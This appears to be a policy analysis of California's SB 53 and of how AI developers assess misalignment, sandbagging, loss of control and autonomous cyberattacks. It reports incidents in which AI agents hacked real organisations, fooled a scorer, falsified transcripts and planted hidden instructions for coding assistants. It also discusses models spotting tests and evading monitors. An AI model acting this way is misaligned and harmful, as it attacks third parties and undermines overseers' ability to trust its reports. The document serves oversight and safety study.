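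Other parts of the exemption were strict. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. If this rule had been in force after July 2026, a developer could hardly have claimed the exemption without considering attacks that no human had ordered.

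Legislators removed the exemption in June 2024 for other reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) objected that developers would be certifying their own models, and before the models existed. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some large models entirely when the bill treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first showing that it was safe. That was an exaggeration, at least for the April text, since a developer could train the model under the bill's safeguards and seek the exemption afterwards.

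*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the exemption, arguing that removing it made the bill more costly without improving safety. This is plausible for a harmless model, whose developer would have had to write a safety protocol for dangers that did not exist, but less so for a model that had qualified for the exemption only because tests showed that attackers could cause the same harm without it.

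SB 53 has no such exemption, but inability arguments still matter under its framework duty. A large developer makes one, even if it doesn't use the term, when it finds that a model is below every capability threshold in its framework and needs no further precautions.

### From an attacker to a model acting alone

Under a law that defines harm by its outcome, the duty to assess covers every listed way of reaching that outcome. Much of the evidence, however, concerns only human attackers, and an AI system acting on its own differs from them in ways that affect its chance of success. Evidence about human attackers therefore does not cover the whole duty.

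SB 53's weapons clause covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance", so tests of how much the model helps people are close to the evidence a developer needs. The autonomous-conduct and evading-control clauses describe what the model itself does. A company that tested only whether its model helps terrorists and hackers might have good evidence under the weapons clause and almost none under the other two.

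Some of the evidence concerns plans that a model might pursue alone. Clymer and colleagues expressly include such plans, and the Google DeepMind safety case covers only these. The premise that all the evidence concerns attackers fits the hacking template much better, because every risk in that template begins with a human threat actor.

The water utility example shows most clearly how an attacker differs from an autonomous system. The table compares the extortionist who breaks in with a model's help and the agent that already runs the plant.

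| | Extortionist with a model | Agent running the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Access | has to break in from outside | starts inside, with its own login |
| Number of copies | one person, at one utility | a copy at every utility that uses the model |
| Persistence | may lose interest, run out of money or be arrested | continues for as long as it runs |
| Need for help | must know what to ask and understand the answers | needs no help with software, but needs people or robots for physical work |

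Access is probably the most important of these. A developer might show convincingly that its model cannot break into a water utility from outside, even when an extortionist is directing it. That result would not apply to an agent that already has a login from its employer and only needs to find one more password.

A human attacker also has some advantages over a model acting alone. An extortionist can rent a van, open a bank account and choose his target, while an agent usually works only where somebody has put it. A test built around a human attacker may therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model would be alone. The objection shows only that the developer does not yet know whether such a model is dangerous.

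### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology comes from a trial that found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

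For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in research. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

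The difference is far too small to show that the models hurt performance, and other results suggest that they helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the group without them. Combining results across tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

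The trial could also have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer could fairly cite it as evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but not as proof that they provided no uplift.

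The study provides much less evidence about a model acting alone. The participants had little practical skill and often did not know how to use the models well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells. Two in five of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis. These obstacles arise when a person works with a model, and they disappear if no person is involved.

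In the earlier example, a drug company's agent orders a pathogen from a contract laboratory under a false description. The laboratory's staff already know how to grow cells, so the agent doesn't have to do the step that many beginners failed at. Its difficult steps are finding a suitable laboratory, deceiving it, and arranging payment and delivery. The trial tested none of these, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. An agent might find the whole plan easier than a beginner would, or it might fail when it first contacts a laboratory.

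One finding does carry over. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and an agent that made such mistakes would probably send useless orders to any laboratory, however skilled its staff. But this is evidence of the models' abilities rather than of uplift, and it is more than a year old. Hong and colleagues report that newer systems specialized in biology make far fewer such errors. They also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what would happen if models could operate tools that automate laboratory work.

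### If the model cannot do it for anyone

Supporters of inability arguments can reasonably reply that these arguments also cover misaligned models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the claim is that a system could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Suppose that a developer switches off a model's safeguards, gives it every useful tool, trains it on examples of success, and finds that it still cannot locate a flaw in a water plant's control software. The model could not find the flaw for an extortionist or for its own purposes, because having an aim that nobody intended does not make it more skilled.

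This reply answers the objection in its general form. In one respect, a model's failure when working alone is better evidence about misalignment than about misuse. A model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack will fail by itself, but it might be very useful to an expert who can do the tenth. But the developer should let the model look for human help during the test, because an agent could hire or deceive somebody to do the missing step.

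The objection is much more damaging to two arguments that developers can easily confuse with true inability. One is that uplift is low because attackers do about as well without the model, and the other is that the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal is not strictly evidence of inability, since a model that declines to explain an attack may still be able to carry it out.

| What the developer shows | Does it cover a human attacker? | Does it cover the model acting alone? |
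|---|---|---|
| The model fails the tasks with safeguards off and full elicitation | largely, unless the attacker can supply the missing step | yes, if these are the right tasks |
| Attackers do about as well without the model | yes, for the kind of attacker tested | no |
| The model refuses harmful requests | yes, until somebody gets around the refusals | no, because nobody makes a request |

The hacking template combines the first two approaches. Its conclusion is about uplift, but it includes tests in which the model works as an agent, because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent. Although the developer runs these tests to assess human attackers, the results are also evidence about autonomous attacks. A company that follows the template may therefore already have the figures it needs to assess misalignment.

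### A model with high skill and almost no uplift

The gap between uplift and capability can be very large. Suppose that testers build 100 imitation power company networks, each with different weaknesses. Experienced attackers without AI break into 60 of them. The model alone, running as an agent with its safeguards off, breaks into 58, including 56 of those 60. When the attackers also use the model, they break into 62, because it adds only the two networks they would have missed.

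The testers also study beginners, who break into 3 of the networks by themselves. Beginners using the public chatbot version of the model break into only 4, because it refuses to help with attacks.

| Who attacks | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced attackers | 60 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 2 points |
| Beginners using the public chatbot | 3 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 1 point |
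| Beginners who can start the unrestricted agent | 3 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 55 points |
| The model alone | not applicable | 58 of 100 | not applicable |

A developer that published only the first two rows could truthfully report almost no uplift, but the third row shows that this result depends on the choice of test. Anyone who can start a capable agent with one sentence can use nearly all of its skill, so a thorough uplift study would have revealed the danger. A highly skilled model can still show low uplift when the people in the study are already experts or cannot draw on its full abilities, but neither condition limits what the model itself can do.

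To turn these rates into expected harm over a year, suppose that five experienced attackers each try to break into one power company. Suppose also that power companies run 10,000 agents built on the model, and that one in 1,000 of those agents tries to break into a network without being asked.

- Extra successful attacks through misuse: 5 × (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.1
- Successful attacks through misalignment: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.58 = 5.8

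On these figures, the model causes 58 times as many successful attacks through misalignment as through misuse. The second calculation does not use uplift. Its result depends mostly on the agents' propensity to attack, and the figure for that, one in 1,000, is invented. If only one agent in 58,000 tried to break in, misalignment and misuse would cause the same number of successful attacks, and if none did, misalignment would cause no attacks.

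No developer could make an inability argument for this model, because the model can carry out an attack. The developer would have to show that its agents almost never attack, or that something would stop them. The two points of uplift accurately measure how much the model helps a human attacker, but they are not evidence for either claim.

### Weaknesses in tests of capability

The reply from full elicitation holds only if the developer has tested the right tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the risks that require the least skill, because a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This is sensible, but the easiest route for an outsider may not be the easiest for an agent. An outsider first needs a way into the network, while an agent already working there might need to forge a log entry, persuade a technician that nothing is wrong, or split a task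 among copies of itself. A model could fail every test of breaking into a network and still be able to do all of these.

Testing copies one at a time creates a similar problem. If each copy can complete only part of an attack, each will fail the test, though a group that shares its discoveries might succeed. Clymer and colleagues address this by having developers first assess each subsystem alone and then assess how several could combine to cause harm. If customers run thousands of copies of a model, a developer that skips the second assessment has not shown that the model is unable to cause harm.

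A model might also perform worse on a test than it could, often because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. A more worrying cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, for example to avoid being shut down. Goemans and colleagues call sandbagging "less relevant" to a safety case that deals only with misuse. That may be right, because a model that hides a skill from its testers might well hide it from a criminal too. But a misaligned model could use the hidden skill itself, so an argument that doesn't rule out sandbagging can be good enough for misuse and still fail for misalignment.

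The usual remedy for sandbagging, where a model pretends to be incapable, is to train the model on examples of people completing the task, which should quickly improve its performance. Clymer and colleagues write that this might fail if there are too few examples, if the model can do the task only by a method the examples do not show, or if a very advanced model resists the training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag.

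In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and some of them falsified their own transcripts, so developers can no longer assume that a model will take a test honestly. But the agents were cheating in order to pass, and an agent trying to get a high score has no obvious reason to hide its skill. The intrusion therefore shows that models can interfere with the records an inability argument relies on, but not that they sandbag.

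The third weakness is that the hacking template is meant to inform decisions about deployment, but a model can cause harm as soon as its developer runs it internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. A safety case completed just before release would have come too late. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting internal use as deployment.

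Lawmakers have had the same difficulty. A late version of California's bill *SB 1047* would have forbidden a developer to use a model, even internally, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban exempted use exclusively for training the model or for its "reasonable evaluation". Some exception was necessary because a developer cannot find out whether a model is dangerous without running it, but the July intrusion began in an evaluation.

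Full elicitation makes this problem worse. To show that a model cannot carry out an attack, testers have to remove its filters (as OpenAI did), give it tools and push it to succeed. If the model is capable of the attack, only the test environment keeps it from doing harm. A developer therefore needs a control argument for the test before it can make an inability argument from the results.

### How much of the argument survives for cyber harm

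When Clymer and colleagues wrote in March 2024, evaluations strongly suggested that AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server. The authors expected developers to rely on inability arguments at first and turn to control arguments as models improved. They rated inability arguments weak in one respect, their applicability to very powerful systems, because a system that can automate half of all intellectual work is likely to have some dangerous abilities.

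Some models can already hack. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion with no human attacker to help them, so OpenAI cannot credibly claim that the models involved are incapable, in the ordinary sense, of a cyberattack.

A developer could still make the narrower claim that its model might break into a software company but could not cause a billion dollars in damage or 51 deaths, the harm SB 53's definition requires. Nothing public about the Hugging Face intrusion contradicts this claim, since the losses were modest and the agents relied partly on exposed login credentials. A power grid may be harder to break into, or its operators may also leave credentials exposed.

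This version is harder to support because it depends on the defences of everyone the model might attack, and the developer cannot test every hospital, bank and waterworks the way it can repeatedly test its own model. The developer would also struggle to show a margin of safety. A model that fails at the easiest puzzles is clearly far from causing a blackout, but one that has already helped to break into a real network has managed several of the steps towards one, and nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are.

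A developer might instead argue that the intrusion needed hundreds of agents. This may be true, because the agents shared credentials and divided up the work. But it supports a safety claim only if customers cannot run many copies that communicate with each other, which depends on controls rather than the model's ability.

Developers of much weaker models can still reasonably argue inability, provided they test the models rather than assuming they are harmless because they are small. According to Anthropic's representative, one of the Claude models that entered real organizations' systems by mistake was not a frontier model. This suggests that training cost is a poor guide to what a model can do once connected to the internet.

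Customers are less able than developers to judge these claims. Barrett and colleagues found that a company building its own safety argument would benefit from a safety case for the model it buys, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. A water utility deciding whether to give an agent access to its controls may therefore not know whether the developer tested the model as an agent inside a plant or only as an adviser to someone trying to break in.

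## What developers assess when the model itself is the source of harm

SB 53 leaves large developers to decide which causes of harm to look for. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all now include loss of control or misalignment in their frameworks. Most of them decide when to take precautions by measuring what a model can do, and they have much less evidence about what it would do without being asked.

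### How five companies define the risk

OpenAI follows the legal texts most closely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU code, and its definition of loss of control combines elements of SB 53 and the code. The inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" comes from the code. Evading the controls of a developer or user comes from SB 53, as does autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

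SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause also covers cyberattacks. OpenAI puts these in a separate category, which it defines as the risk of "enabling" large attacks. An attack that nobody ordered, such as the relay agent's, fits neither category exactly, though OpenAI could treat it as evading control. OpenAI's top cyber tier includes models that find and exploit flaws without human intervention, so OpenAI measures whether a model could attack alone, though not whether it would. OpenAI also gives the severity threshold as more than 50 fatalities, while the statute counts serious injuries too. Under OpenAI's wording, the town's poisoning would not qualify if everyone recovered, but this probably has no legal effect because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example.

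Google DeepMind treats misalignment together with the ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up such research could worsen several other risks. The weapons and cyber categories in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover only models "assisting" in an attack, so an attack by the model itself has to come under misalignment.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes an "outcomes-led approach", in which Meta first names a catastrophe and then works out how a model might contribute to it. Meta departs from this approach for loss of control and does not name the catastrophes, because many "may not be reasonably foreseeable". It instead tracks two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation.

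Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if people permanently lost control of a powerful system. This reasoning is also relevant to SB 53, which covers only foreseeable risks. Foreseeing that such a loss of control would lead to some disaster is arguably enough to create a duty to assess the risk, although a developer might argue that a harm it cannot describe is not foreseeable.

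xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists loss of control as a risk of its own but calls the exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". xAI adds that many of them assume abilities such as hacking, which it already tracks for misuse. This is an inability argument, and a fair one for a model that cannot hack. It offers no reassurance about a model that can.

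### Where the companies set their thresholds

OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy, ability to deceive, and potential for unauthorized action. At the second tier, the model roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself.

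The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably would not have met the second tier's condition on evading detection, because they wrote down their plans openly. Even so, their attack went on for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed. A threshold based on evasion works only if someone is monitoring agents closely enough that they would have to hide an attack to carry it out.

Google DeepMind's threshold has a similar basis but is defined relative to weak oversight. A model reaches it when its situational awareness and ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms" mean that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Below that level, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the necessary capabilities. Above it, the company must either reduce the risk with safeguards or judge the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities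 that would cause significant harm. The company's previous *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, described its misalignment levels as illustrations and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one of its scenarios, such as an AI system that disables the software monitoring it. Its framework generally leaves gradual harms to other safety processes, so the deaths from cancelled hospital scans would probably fall outside it, as they do under SB 53. xAI's framework refers to risk tiers but sets none for loss of control. xAI had promised "quantitative thresholds" in the December 2025 version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

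| Company | Separate risk? | Threshold | Evidence | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes, as "AI sabotage and loss of control" | tiers of capability | capability evaluations, with separate reports on sabotage risk | not mentioned in its announcement |
| OpenAI | yes | three tiers, mostly exploratory | evaluations and expert testing | "in some cases" |
| Google DeepMind | combined with AI research | stealth and awareness of its situation | capability tests, then propensities and safeguards | if high-risk |
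| Meta | yes | substantial contribution to a loss of evaluation or monitoring | tests of capability and propensity | yes, with risk reports |
| xAI | yes | none stated | tests for deception and sycophancy, sandbox trials, monitoring | only in general terms |

The entry for Anthropic relies on Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for SB 53.

### Models that have not been released

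SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" as one example. OpenAI's framework applies to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models, but it covers internal models only for the risk in that example. An employee who used an unreleased model to design a weapon would pose a risk from internal use even if the model circumvented no oversight. OpenAI could answer that its other safety policies cover this case, but SB 53 requires the framework itself to address risk from internal use.

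Google DeepMind makes the opposite choice about employees and models. It requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. For misalignment, it also requires a review before "high-risk internal deployments", but not for further development. It is unclear whether a hacking evaluation like OpenAI's would count as a high-risk deployment or as development.

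Meta expects loss of control to be about as likely in internal use as in any other deployment. It promises to assess internal use regularly and, where appropriate, to send the authorities a report based on monitoring and tests. Meta may also stop developing a model that reaches its highest risk level, which matters if the model might cause harm before it is finished.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

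SB 53 does not require a separate category for loss of control, a test of propensity or any particular threshold. The EU code requires signatories to assess loss of control but lets them choose their own risk tiers, as METR notes in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR revised the template in November 2025 to take account of SB 53, adding a section on internal-use risk reports. This suggests what SB 53 contributes, while most of the template's language on misalignment comes from the EU code.

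A company's own promises can still become binding, because SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks. The watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore required special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

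A company can reduce its exposure to such claims by keeping its legal framework separate from its more ambitious policy. Anthropic says its compliance framework is its document for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. A company that broke a promise about misalignment found only in its voluntary policy could argue that it had not violated its SB 53 framework. The state could still act if the company had made a materially false statement about the risk.

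Keeping the documents separate is defensible, because if every stated ambition could lead to a fine, lawyers would advise companies to state fewer of them. But readers need to know which document they are reading, because only one is clearly enforceable under the provision on frameworks.

### Evidence about what a model does unasked

Once a model can cause a harm, the developer needs evidence of how likely it is to do so without being asked. Testers could get some of this evidence from the water utility test described earlier, in which an agent has a password within reach. They would run the test several hundred times and change one thing at a time, such as whether an operator appears to be watching.

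Developers need to measure capability and propensity differently. One success can be enough to show that a model is able to do something. In its first round of hacking tests, for example, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each puzzle and measures how likely it is to succeed at least once. Meta moves on to harder tests if that likelihood reaches 75 percent, which requires a success rate of only about 13 percent per attempt. Propensity is how often a model does something, so the tester also has to count all the runs in which the model didn't do it, and those runs have to resemble real use.

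Such a test finds only the misbehavior its designers thought of. In an alignment audit, investigators look more broadly for aims that the developer did not intend. They might question the model, invent new scenarios, search its training data or examine its internal workings. They might discover, for example, a habit of hiding failed tests that nobody had designed an experiment to find. An audit cannot show that nothing else is hidden, and finding a bad aim doesn't remove it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) commented that "detection is not prevention", a similar objection to relying on methods that inspect a model's internals or its written reasoning.

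Records of internal use have an advantage over both methods because the model is doing real work. If a model gives itself administrator rights during a night of training experiments, the log captures behavior in a situation that no tester set up. But a company's engineers may give the model different tasks than its customers do, and they can count only the incidents their monitoring catches. A clean record at an AI company is also weak evidence of how the same model would behave with access to a power grid.

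Meta says it will describe how each frontier model should behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power coercively, test the model against that description, and publish the results. Outsiders could then compare the model's conduct with a standard Meta had set in advance.

### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

A developer's assessment can depend on a threshold that is hard to judge. On 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, a level of ability in AI research. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that reached this level required an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had mitigated them.

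The claim means that the model cannot do enough AI research to trigger the requirement, which leaves open whether it might sabotage the work it can do. A model well below the level of an expert researcher could still alter a safety test's results.

Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence for the claim was weakening, writing that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Standard tests are of limited help when a model does well on most of them, and experts may then disagree about whether it could do a researcher's whole job.

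Anthropic therefore decided not to rely on the threshold alone. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was sensible, because it could then assess sabotage risk without waiting for agreement about the model's research ability. But the promise was voluntary, and Anthropic itself judges which models are "clearly" more capable.

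Outside review could make developers' risk reports more credible. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on choosing external reviewers for its risk reports and the access they receive. By contrast, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the updated framework, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

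### Unsanctioned actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, obtained some of the most direct evidence by accident. It tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

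Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so the agents did not escape from anything. Their actions included sending real people malicious files and planting hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. Agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without being specifically told to.

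The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested, and that AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

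Deception of this kind would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, because it targeted a member of the public and the statute covers only deception of the developer. It is still relevant to the developers' frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have evidence from a government tester that their models may attack strangers without being asked when the models have internet access and no filters.

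### What such rates can and cannot support

The result shows that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes act against outsiders without being asked. The autonomous-conduct clause needs its own evidence because a study of how much Mythos 5 helps human hackers would not have revealed this behavior.

The live-internet figure of 8.2 percent (10 of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of any one model's propensity for unsanctioned action because it combines seven models. Five of them took no such action, and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, Mythos 5 would have had about 17 and taken unsanctioned action in roughly half of them. If it had 60 runs, its rate would be 15 percent.

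Multiplying the overall rate of 8.2 percent by the number of agents in use also would not predict how many of a company's customers will suffer an attack. Most customers don't give an agent a hacking assignment, and the public version of a model has its filters on.

Tests can also miss rare misbehavior. If a model behaves well in all of 122 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 2.5 percent, by a common rule of thumb (3 divided by 122). In the earlier example of 10,000 agents at power companies, misalignment caused as many successful attacks as misuse even if only one agent in 58,000 tried to break in. Showing that the rate was lower would take about 174,000 runs with no attempts, and those runs would have to be representative of the agents' actual work.

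Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Suppose a model recognizes this in 80 percent of runs and breaks the rules in 0.5 percent of those runs, but breaks them 4 percent of the time when it believes the situation is real. The testers would observe a rate of 1.2 percent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4), less than a third of the rate in real use.

Recognizing a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes it is in a game may attack a simulated company that it would leave alone in reality. But the belief can itself be dangerous. When Claude models intruded into three real networks, they thought, by Anthropic's account, that they were still in an exercise. Meta and OpenAI both include awareness of being tested in their accounts of loss of control, and xAI says it is working on more realistic test environments. More realism should help, but testers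 cannot find out whether a model would black out a region by letting it try on a real grid.

### Two conclusions from weak evidence

One response is to limit the legal duty to harms for which a developer can show that its model is safe. Developers can test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking by giving it recognizable tasks and comparing its performance with that of humans, but there is no accepted way to prove that a model will not later pursue an unintended aim in a situation its testers never imagined. Requiring such proof would either ban every capable model or lead developers to write long documents that reassure people without good reason. Meta already applies a version of this limit by restricting its framework to risks for which it can describe a causal pathway and simulate at least part of it.

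The opposite view is that uncertainty should count against deployment. The developer chooses to release the model, knows most about it and earns the revenue, while other people bear much of the risk. On this view, a developer should not put an agent in charge of a water plant unless it can show that doing so is safe. Some companies accept part of this reasoning. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Meta's most serious risk level includes new catastrophic risks that the company can neither mitigate nor "adequately characterize or bound with current methods".

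SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses a risk and to summarize the results, which a developer can do honestly even when the results are inconclusive. The argument for excluding misalignment from this duty would be persuasive if the law required proof of safety, but it does not. Excluding misalignment because the evidence is poor would also reward companies for not collecting evidence.

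A general rule against deployment under uncertainty is too strict. No realistic number of tests could exclude a propensity of one in 58,000, so the rule would keep a capable model from summarizing documents as well as from running a dam, even though the uncertainty matters far more for the dam. A developer that cannot estimate how often its agent will disobey can still identify what the agent could reach if it did, and limit that access. The water utility, for example, might let the agent recommend settings but give only the operators the passwords needed to change them.
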